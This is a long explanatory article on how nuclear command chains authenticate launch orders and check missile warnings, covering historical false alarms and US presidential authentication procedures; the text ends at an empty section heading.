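# How nuclear command chains establish who ordered a launch, and what automation changes

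## What a launch order has to prove

A nuclear launch order is an instruction from a state's leadership to its armed forces to fire nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings to the leadership and orders back to the forces. The American version grew piece by piece. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for Congress, cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Crews cannot recall or disarm an American ballistic missile after launch, so every check on the order has to come before then.

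In outline, the chain begins when a satellite or radar detects what looks like a missile launch and officers in a command centre assess the report. If it looks serious, they bring the national leader into a conference with advisers. If the leader decides to fire, the command centre puts the order into a message, which in the United States is a short encrypted text called an Emergency Action Message (EAM). A crew in a bunker, submarine or aircraft compares the codes in the message with its own, then unlocks and fires the weapon. A leader can also start the process without a warning of attack. The chain also has to survive damage. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists lasting control over the surviving forces among its functions, alongside detection, conference and sending an authenticated order.

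### Five questions inside one

An officer who asks "is this order genuine?" could mean any of five things:

1. Did the message come from the command centre, unaltered?
2. Did the leader it names give the order?
3. Was that person entitled to give it?
4. Was the order lawful?
5. Was the belief behind it true?

Codes are a good way to establish where a message came from. If the code in an incoming order matches the one in the crew's safe, the sender had access to material that only the command centre should have. A match proves less if anyone else could have obtained the codes.

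Codes can only partly show that the leader gave the order. The American president carries a card with a code on it. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that this code identifies the president to the command centre and does not launch missiles, as is commonly thought. Strictly, it confirms only that the speaker has the card, so the officers on the line must judge by other means whether the right person is holding it and speaking freely. The launch crew takes no part in that exchange. Its own code check covers only the message from the command centre, and it has to trust that the command centre checked the president's identity.

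Law and politics, not codes, determine who is entitled to order a launch. In the United States the president has sole authority, which means that one person can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. Knight-Boyle traces the written rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper and finds the Pentagon repeating it in 2024. But instructions that President Eisenhower approved in 1959 let certain commanders order nuclear use against a major attack if they could not reach him in time, so an order could have been within the rules without coming from the president.

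A launch order must also be lawful, which American military law treats as a separate test. Kehler (2017), in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, told a Senate committee that service members must follow orders that are legal and come from appropriate authority, and must question and ultimately refuse orders that fail on either count. Kehler had led US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The legal principles he named are military necessity, distinction (between military targets and civilians) and proportionality. Senior officers who know why the president wants a strike can apply these principles, but a launch crew can't because, as Knight-Boyle points out, it receives almost no context with the order. Kehler's answer is that crews need "complete confidence" that the people above them have enforced the law, so a crew's judgment that its order is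 legal depends on trusting its superiors.

A launch order can pass every check of identity and authority and still rest on a false belief. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pressed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The alert came from the proper agency over the proper channels, but no missile was coming. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correcting text message. A president who believed a false warning of that kind could issue such an order. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) considers whether an attack is real and whether the president launches. It thinks two of the four combinations are preventable disasters: an uncertain president does not respond to a real attack, or the president launches when there is no attack. Better codes would not prevent either one, because codes don't verify whether an attack is real.

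### Authorisation, authentication, attribution

Authorisation, authentication and attribution are separate matters. *Authorisation* is the decision to use nuclear weapons, made by someone entitled to make it. *Authentication* is the check that a message or person is what it claims to be. It does not show that the order is wise or lawful. *Attribution* is working out who was behind an order or act, whether from inside the chain or from another state.

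A launch order can pass authentication without being authorised. Someone inside a command centre with access to the codes might send a flawless message that no president had approved, and the crew would authenticate it. An authorised order can also fail authentication if the president's message arrives garbled, and the crew would be right to reject it. Attribution matters most to people who can see neither the decision nor the codes. An adversary tracking a missile has to infer whether the leadership launched it, a subordinate did, or something malfunctioned.

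### Always and never

A state can't keep adding checks until every question about a launch order has a good answer, because checks that guard against unauthorised use can also impede a launch the leadership has ordered. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Peter Feaver (2017), a political scientist at Duke University, told senators that measures which help meet one of these requirements can weaken the other. Feaver gave this problem its usual name, the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the leadership orders their use, because an adversary who thinks a first strike could disable them has a reason to strike early in a crisis. They must never go off otherwise, because a single accidental or unauthorised detonation might start a war.

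Requiring a second key-holder makes an unordered launch less likely but makes a proper order more likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that one officer can fire a weapon alone, and that in a given crisis this officer has a 1 in 100 chance of firing without an order and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to fire when ordered, through death, absence, refusal or confusion. If the weapon instead has two locks, and a second officer with the same odds acts independently, an unordered launch requires both officers to fire without an order. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times lower than with one officer. An ordered launch requires both officers to carry out the order, and the chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 in 100, so the chance that a proper order fails roughly doubles.

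Designers can win back the loss by duplication. Give a second pair of officers the means to fire the same weapon, let either pair suffice, and the figures become:

| Arrangement | Launch without an order | No launch when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two officers, both needed | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in 100 |
| Two such pairs, either enough | about 2 in 10,000 | about 4 in 10,000 |

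The last row beats the first on both counts, but adding more pairs of officers doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the arithmetic assumes that people fail independently. One convincing forgery deceives all four officers, and one destroyed transmitter leaves all four waiting. The obvious remedy for a destroyed transmitter is predelegation, which gives subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Feaver uses it to illustrate the trade-off. It may defeat an enemy's plan to cut off the leadership, but it raises the risk that someone uses a weapon without authority or in the confusion of battle.

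People also respond to the safeguards placed on them. Feaver divides the system into hardware (the locks), software (the rules about who holds the codes) and "wetware" (the people), and reports that past reviews found more trouble in the rules and the people than in the equipment. He also describes a "paradox of control". As senior commanders tighten control, they risk leaving subordinates unable to do their jobs and give them more reason to invent work-arounds that the commanders don't know about. For example, if a two-officer crew lets one person look after both keys, the second lock no longer provides a check by a second person.

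Feaver told the committee that there is no single best balance, because it shifts with technology and the threats a country faces. Narang (2020) notes that some states may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds, with consequences for the risk of unauthorised use. War on the Rocks, an American national-security magazine, says weapons should always launch when a "legitimate authority" orders it and never when no "legal order" exists. These requirements conflict when a president who is entitled to give orders gives an illegal one, because the first requires the launch and the second forbids it. Whether someone is entitled to give an order and whether that order is lawful therefore have to be treated as separate questions.

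### In, on and out of the loop

A person or a machine could do the work at each link in the chain. Feaver said in 2017 that removing people from the launch sequence altogether had been technically possible for decades, but that every generation of strategic leaders had understood this to be foolhardy. His reason was that people bring risks but may also catch a mistake.

The terms for the human role come from conventional weapons. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves. A human is *on the loop* when the system can act by itself and a person can only intervene to stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and no person can approve or stop it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) credits the US Defense Department with a 2012 definition of "in the loop", under which a system must "require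 human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets".

The department's policy directive of that year is worth reading against this, because it does not use the phrase. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines types of weapon instead:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. This corresponds to a human in the loop.
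- A *human-supervised autonomous* weapon system selects and engages targets by itself, but lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This corresponds to a human on the loop.
- An *autonomous* weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The supervised kind is a subset of this class, and the rest of the class corresponds roughly to a human out of the loop.

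Even in the semi-autonomous class, the directive lets machines find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, provided that a person decides which targets to engage.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says the Pentagon's current directive deliberately omits "human in the loop". He worked in the office that rewrote the policy in 2023, and he would drop loop language for conventional weapons because it suggests continuous supervision that ordinary guided missiles don't have. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launching the weapon. Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons. The United States has a policy of keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision to use them, and other nuclear states have made their own pledges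 in different words.

The word "informing" extends the idea well beyond the 2012 definitions, which concern the choice of a target. A nuclear decision depends on information about events that machines help to gather and interpret. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe missile-warning systems that use fixed rules to identify a launch and its path and pass the result to human operators for validation. A person can therefore be fully in the loop when the decision is made and still be approving a response to something that only sensors and software have detected. Human approval establishes that a person made the decision, but whether that person acted on a true belief depends on how good the validation was.

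### What outsiders can know

Most operating details are secret, and Feaver warned the senators that actual practice depends on specifics that outsiders struggle to assess. The public record consists of several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses.

Official handbooks and instructions are good evidence of design and policy, but they need careful reading. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* states that nuclear use requires the president's explicit authorisation, and there is no reason to doubt that this is the rule. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) describes communications running to the nuclear forces from "the President or Secretary of Defense". That passage is about where the connections run, and it does not settle whether the secretary may also order a launch.

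Declassified papers show what officials did when they did not expect an audience, but they become public only long afterward, so the best-documented arrangements are usually ones that no longer apply. Eisenhower's 1959 instructions, for example, were released about forty years after he approved them.

Memoirs appear sooner than official papers, but memoirists have reputations to protect. President Truman insisted in his memoir that the final decision on where and when to use the atomic bomb was his. The July 1945 directive ordering the bombing cites the approval of the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff. General Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted it, and Knight-Boyle concludes from the surrounding papers that Truman was not involved in issuing the order. She also says he could have stopped the bombing, so the papers do not clear him of responsibility. They do show that the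 first nuclear strike order did not rest on the president's signature, which a reader of the memoir would not guess.

For recent practice, outsiders rely on interviews and testimony. Knight-Boyle spoke to Kehler and to Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, and both described a formal procedure for telling the president about a possible attack. Other people with experience of the system have said the notification could be as informal as a call to his mobile phone. Both accounts may be honest, since practice changes between administrations and each witness saw only part of it, but outsiders have no document to check them against.

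There is even less evidence for many other nuclear states. Narang writes that analysts in most cases infer a country's command arrangements from its broader nuclear strategy. So a statement about who can release weapons in such a country may be a deduction from what its strategy would need, unsupported by any handbook, archive or witness.

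## How a warning of attack is checked before anyone is asked to decide

A president facing a surprise attack would be acting on reports from machines, and officers would have between a few minutes and half an hour to decide whether to believe them. Codes can't help with that decision, so the officers compare one instrument with another, consider whether what the screens show makes sense, and call in more senior people if they can't dismiss the warning.

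### From a heat signature to a conference call

American satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it lights. Ground stations process the data and send it to US Strategic Command, to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then give their commanders a confidence assessment, a judgment of how likely it is that the data show a missile attack. According to Knight-Boyle, the president would probably hear of the warning if confidence is high enough, especially if the country is already in a crisis with the suspected attacker.

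Radars report later, because a missile has to rise above their horizon first. The American sites are in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. For an attack with land-based missiles from another continent, the timings are roughly these:

| Time after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| Almost at once | Satellites detect the rocket engines |
| A few minutes | Commanders receive a first confidence assessment, and the president may join the call |
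| About 10 minutes | Ground radars begin to track the missiles |
| About 30 minutes | The missiles land |

A warning of attack should rest on two sources that work on different physical principles, which specialists call dual phenomenology. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects a solid object in flight, so something that causes a false reading in one should not cause a false reading in the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, called this requirement a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system.

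A president who waits for the second source, radar, loses about a third of a land-based missile's flight time. Submarines can fire from much closer. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, puts the warning from one 1960s system at three to seven minutes for missiles fired from off the American coast. It also reports that radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice of land-based missiles, and that the satellites of the 1970s raised this to 25 to 30 minutes. But for much of the added time only the satellites can have reported anything, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radars report.

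The conferences are the human part of the check. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels as they stood in 1980:

- A *missile display conference* linked the duty officers at the main command posts. It ended when NORAD's commander judged that the data did or did not show a threat.
- A *threat assessment conference* added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and let commanders take first steps to protect their forces.
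- A *missile attack conference* brought in the president. Nobody had ever convened one.

The present procedure is similar. Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that it is a "graduated set of activities" that brings in more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. If the sensors showed a massive surprise attack, though, the officers in charge would probably bring in the president immediately, after less review than they would give a report of a smaller attack.

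### How often the alarm goes off

By Hart and Goldwater's count, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. They held another 147, or nearly two a week, to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. The routine conferences followed real physical events that the sensors had picked up, or changes to the sensors, so it is misleading to quote such totals as false alarms, as writers sometimes do. NORAD spokesmen thought that a separate problem, faults in computers and communications equipment, produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

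Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. One of them involved real missiles, which a Soviet unit fired from the Kuril Islands during training in March 1980. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described the alarm to the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). He reported that the "fan" for one of the launches, the area where the missile might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected the launch, but the projection of where the missile was going was wrong.

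Officers can also check a warning against the order in which sensors would detect a real attack. In June 1978 a radar that normally picks up missiles near the end of their flight indicated an attack. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, recorded a conference that lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found a computer mistake. He thought an attack very unlikely from the start, because sensors earlier in the warning sequence would have detected a real raid first.

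On 3 October 1979 a radar detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel Odom at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

### Thule and the Moon, October 1960

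The first American missile-warning radar, at Thule in Greenland, had no satellites to back it up. Planners wanted at least 15 minutes' warning before impact, according to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's official history of the radar network. On 5 October 1960, echoes from the Moon caused the radar to send NORAD signals indicating a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent, according to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*.

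In the usual story, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, doubted the warning. He asked where Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York, at the United Nations. Slemon reasoned that Moscow would not start a nuclear war with its own leader in the target area. This account comes from Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, so the dialogue may be unreliable. The National Security Archive cites an official study to confirm the Moon echoes. It also says that people quickly understood the warning to be false, but not how quickly.

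Whatever the 99.9 per cent figure measured, it can't have accounted for Khrushchev's travel plans. A computer can rate how closely a signal resembles a missile raid, but the chance that a raid is under way also depends on how likely one was before the signal arrived.

### What a second alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. Each of two sensors detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. These figures are illustrative and don't describe a real system.

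Over a billion days there would be 1,000 attacks. One sensor would detect 990 of them but would also give about a million false alarms. So an officer who knows only that this sensor has gone off should put the chance of an attack at 990 in about 1,001,000, or roughly 0.1%. Although the sensor detects 99% of attacks, nearly all its alarms are false because attacks are so rare.

Now suppose both sensors go off. If their false alarms are independent, both will give one on the same day only about 1,000 times in the billion days (a billion × 0.001 × 0.001). Both will detect a real attack about 980 times, so the chance of an attack is 980 in 1,980, or about 50%. But if the false alarms have a common cause, both sensors go off falsely together, and there are again a million false alarms.

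| What the officer knows | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 990 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| Two independent alarms | 980 | about 1,000 | about 50% |
| Two alarms, one common cause | 980 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |

A second alarm can thus multiply the odds of an attack by about a thousand or leave them unchanged, and the screens may look the same either way. Even partial dependence between the sensors makes a second alarm much weaker evidence. If only 1 false alarm in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, those shared faults add 10,000 false double alarms to the thousand that occur by coincidence. The chance that a double alarm means a real attack then falls from about 50% to about 8%.

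The absence of a detection is also evidence. If both sensors are working and each independently has a 1 percent chance of missing a real attack, the chance that both miss it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. When a display shows hundreds of missiles and neither sensor detects any, the display is almost certainly wrong.

The starting odds are the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody can measure the daily chance of nuclear war. Suppose that in a severe crisis officers raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000. A single alarm would then mean about a 50% chance of attack, and so would two alarms with a common cause. Officers would be far more likely to believe a false alarm, even though the equipment is no more reliable than it was the day before.

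### November 1979: one error on many screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile raid. The National Security Archive puts the count at 1,400 missiles. The main official account, a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, mentions more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the display. Odom forwarded the memorandum to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The staff could not tell at once that the picture was false, and they began the procedures for a mass attack.

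The reported missiles came from a test scenario that had entered the live computer system. As designed, the system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Several headquarters agreed because they were all receiving the same data from NORAD, which makes this a common-cause error. In the terms of the example, the extra screens did not raise the chance of an attack above what it was after a single alarm.

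Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, could check the warning against sensor data that reached them directly, without passing through NORAD's computers. In less than 60 seconds they had noticed things that could not have been present in a real mass attack. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches to match those on the display, and the radars showed no submarine missiles.

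Brown says that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment. Either delay would leave plenty of time before land-based missiles arrived, but would use up most or all of the warning time for missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast.

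Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces were also put on higher alert. Kimball (2019) says in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that commanders had not ordered a higher alert for any American nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his account is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the event and other officials could check his claim.

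The best-known story about the November alarm is probably about a different one, in the early hours of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, and then 2,200. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The June alarm fits the hour and the numbers better, and Odom listened in on the conference call that night. Brzezinski or Gates may have confused the two, but this is an inference from the timings, and no document settles it.

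No one established exactly how the test data got in. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), the commander of NORAD, wrote after months of testing that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had already assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. NORAD later also moved software testing to a separate site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, the congressional auditors.

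### June 1980: a chip that typed twos

The next failure also began inside NORAD's equipment, but the false warning was less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Even so, in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

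*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's report to Carter, describes the next half hour almost minute by minute. After six minutes, SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve, the Pentagon's screens showed 200, and shortly afterwards they showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference, which ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

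The officers had stopped believing the warning long before that, within two to three minutes according to Brown's *False Missile Alerts* (1980). Hart and Goldwater list the officers' three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The disagreement between screens in June was a strong sign of a fault, but agreement would not have confirmed an attack, since the screens had also agreed during the false alarm of November 1979.

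Hart and Goldwater wrote that the duty officer called the higher conference partly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was coming. Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher on Russian nuclear forces, later reconstructed the episode in *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) and found that the accounts differ in places.

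Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, the device constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their information by another route, so they showed no attack, and its staff could not see what the device was sending.

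The same device had already made SAC's screens show 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May. It failed again on 6 June, while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. A software fix made after 3 June did not catch the error immediately. NORAD then gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

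Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the equipment's errors. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these incidents, thought this conclusion was too reassuring. He argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape when the faults pointed to deeper problems in the design of the command system. The same false alarm could have been more dangerous during a political crisis, or if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

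Both judgments fit the record. People caught the errors, and they could do so because direct lines from the sensors let them check NORAD's display. Human judgment alone would have been a much weaker safeguard. Agahi (2026) suggests in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that artificial intelligence might add another check by flagging readings that point to a faulty sensor.

Brown also told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers, who had seemed confused once they knew the data were wrong, could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy who understood that stray data could confuse the controllers might try to produce it deliberately.

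### The Soviet and Russian cases

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when its computers reported the launch of an American Minuteman missile and then of four more. He judged the warning false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) places the episode in a period of high tension, when the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

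Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: he expected the United States to open a war with a barrage rather than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Radar would have picked up real missiles some minutes later than the satellites did, so the lack of radar detections became evidence only as time passed. He later said he was not certain until about 23 minutes had gone by and nothing had landed. Investigators eventually found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for missile launches, according to Johnson's Russia List's *Nuclear Near Miss*.

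Petrov monitored data several levels below anyone who could order a launch. Alerts went automatically to the air defence forces, the general staff and the national leadership, so he was not the only barrier. Podvig thinks nobody would have launched on that information, and he doubts the popular claim that Petrov saved the world, although the article he wrote with Forden and Postol is subtitled "Colonel Petrov's good judgment". His view is a judgment about how Soviet commanders would have behaved. It is more plausible than the claim that everything depended on one officer, but outsiders have no Soviet record of the night as detailed as Brown's memoranda.

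How Russia checks a warning is harder to document. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a track that could have belonged to a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators. The warning went far enough up the chain of command to activate the briefcase that links the Russian president to his commanders. Within minutes the track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

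Much of the drama in later accounts comes from President Yeltsin's remark that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and from interviews with former officers. Some specialists on Russian command hold that the alarm went through its normal stages and never came close to a launch order. The active briefcase shows that the leadership could have held a conference, but not that anyone advised Yeltsin to fire or that he considered it. The incident is better evidence that a routine notice wasn't passed on than that a war was narrowly avoided.

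### Launch on warning

In all five cases, the longer people waited, the more evidence they had that no attack was coming. *Launch on warning*, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before it lands, limits how long they can wait.

The argument for launching on warning is that land-based missiles stand in known places and an attacker would try to destroy them, so a leader who waits may lose them. The National Security Archive (2019) describes another motive in American war plans. Planners classed Soviet and Chinese missile bases, airfields and command centres as "time urgent" targets and wanted to strike them as soon as warning came in, because that would have been the best chance to hit the enemy's remaining weapons before they left the ground.

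In the late 1970s the Pentagon wrote a "launch under attack" option into its war plans. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the system, argued that this eroded older safeguards, such as confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Critics of the high alert status of American land-based missiles also argue that a false warning is more dangerous when missiles are ready to fire almost instantly.

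In 1980 Brown said there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. The incidents of 1979 and 1980 support him up to a point, but the actions being considered were easy to undo. SAC could order its crews to start their engines within two minutes because it could order them to stop again, and even bombers in the air can turn back, but missiles can't. Deciding well about whether to warm up aircraft is only limited evidence that people would decide well about whether to fire missiles, a decision nobody has had to make on a warning.

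If the direct sensor lines had been down on 9 November 1979, and the president had believed NORAD's display and ordered a launch, none of the later checks on identity and codes would have exposed the mistake. A properly authenticated order would have gone out in response to an attack that existed only as test data.

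## How the United States identifies the president and turns the decision into an order

Officers first bring the president into an emergency conference, where he and his advisers can discuss the warning without anyone preparing to take an order. If he wants to consider nuclear options, the call becomes a *decision conference*, the formal procedure for choosing a strike, checking the president's identity and passing on the order. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Chiefs planner, told Knight-Boyle that the deputy director of operations at the Pentagon's National Military Command Center starts and runs the decision conference.

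The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would advise him if he asked. But the president can order a launch without any of them. Some might be out of reach in a surprise attack, and he is free to ignore the others.

### The briefcase and its menu

A military aide, usually a major or the naval equivalent, follows the president everywhere with a 40-to-45-pound briefcase known as the "football". It holds communications equipment and the "black book" of strike options. Burr, a senior analyst at the National Security Archive, traces the football to the Eisenhower years, when a White House aide thought of carrying emergency papers in a satchel (Burr, 2025).

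Early in 1962 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs what he would say to the Pentagon's war room to launch an immediate strike, and how the people there would know that the instruction was his. By November the Pentagon had supplied a folder of emergency procedures for the satchel. Burr says the folder may have contained the answers.

The options take far longer to prepare than to choose. The president sets out his objectives in written guidance, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions, and military planners match weapons to targets. Lawyers review the work throughout. The black book summarises the options for a president who may have only minutes to choose. Knight-Boyle credits its simple format to President Carter, who complained that the book was too dense, and a later aide compared the simplified version to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Burr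 describes Kennedy-era material that explained the war plan with cartoons and colour schemes, so Carter was probably not the first president to need a simpler version.

A president who wants none of the prepared strike options can ask Strategic Command for a different one. Its planners could put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, although lawyers would still review it. In a crisis, the planners would not have time to design a strike with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives.

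### From the president's voice to a coded message

Before the command centre accepts an order, its officers ask the president to identify himself. He answers with a code from a plastic card, nicknamed the "biscuit", which he carries or leaves in the briefcase. Knight-Boyle reports that the card holds a random code generated daily by a machine at the National Security Agency, but Wright (2017), in *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, describes a list of letters from which the president must give the right one.

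The command centre then converts his decision into an Emergency Action Message. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long, and the officers could send it about a minute after the president gives the order. According to Knight-Boyle, it contains:

- the strike plan the president has chosen;
- the time to launch;
- authentication codes for the crews to check;
- codes that unlock the missiles and warheads.

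A message this short can order a very large attack because it refers to an existing plan. A crew in a missile bunker enters the plan's number into its computer, which assigns the targets. Published descriptions of the message don't mention a reason for the order, a record of who advised the president, or the president's own code. If the message does leave out his code, the crews would have no separate proof that the order came from him.

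If an attack destroyed the Pentagon's centre, a command aircraft could take over, and one is always ready to take off within minutes.

### What the card proves

A correct code confirms only that the speaker has the card. Officers can still infer that the speaker is probably the president, because few other people could get the card and they have other evidence besides the code. Weaver says the command centre reaches the president through the White House Military Office, which connects him to a secure line. Advisers who know him will often also be on the call.

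Authentication does not show that the president is of sound mind or that the order is lawful. A president who was drunk, delirious or acting under a threat could still read the code correctly, though the people on the call might notice that something was wrong.

Presidents have reportedly lost the card several times. After a gunman shot President Reagan in March 1981, the aide with the briefcase was left behind at the Washington Hilton while Reagan went to the hospital. Doctors and nurses removed his clothes and, with them, the card. Burr says someone later found it in a shoe, while Knight-Boyle says the FBI recovered it from a hospital trash can. Both accounts agree that Reagan was separated from the card and the briefcase.

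Carter is said to have sent his code card to the dry cleaner's in a suit. President Clinton reportedly lost his for months without the responsible officials finding out. That story is hard to reconcile with the claim that the codes change every day, because officials should have discovered the loss when he needed a new code the next morning. Perhaps the codes changed less often than writers say, or perhaps nobody checked that he had the current ones. No public official description of the card resolves the question.

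A president who loses the card may be unable to prove who he is when he needs to. This is more likely to cause trouble than someone else finding the card, because a finder would still lack the secure line and the president's voice. The Clinton story is therefore mainly a failure on the "always" side of the always/never dilemma.

### Who wakes whom

At a hearing in November 2017, Feaver distinguished cases where the military wakes the president from cases where the president wakes the military, though both use the same procedure. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the hearing record as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

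When the military wakes the president, officers have seen signs of an attack and want a decision. A land-based missile's flight lasts half an hour, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than ten minutes of that time to decide. Wright thinks the briefing might last less than a minute. Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever order the president gave.

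When the president wakes the military, there is no incoming attack and no deadline. Feaver imagined a president who calls in a rage and wants something done. Such a president would need many people to cooperate, and their questions would slow him down. Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have called his operations centre to ask, "Why am I being awakened by the president asking about nuclear weapons?"

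The card check is the same whether the officers wake the president or he wakes them. When they wake him, they already know why he is considering nuclear weapons, though the warning that led them to do so may be false. It is cause for concern if he wakes them and they can see no obvious reason.

Weaver is more worried about a president who behaves erratically during a war. Officers would have an obvious reason to discuss nuclear weapons, so the call would not seem strange, and a strike would be easier to justify legally. Weaver thinks, for example, that a strike that kills 7 million Russian civilians but saves 170 million Americans could be proportionate if the planners could show that it would have that effect. A president making a bad decision in a war might have a plausible argument of this kind, and officers would have little time to check the numbers.

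### The dispute over sole authority

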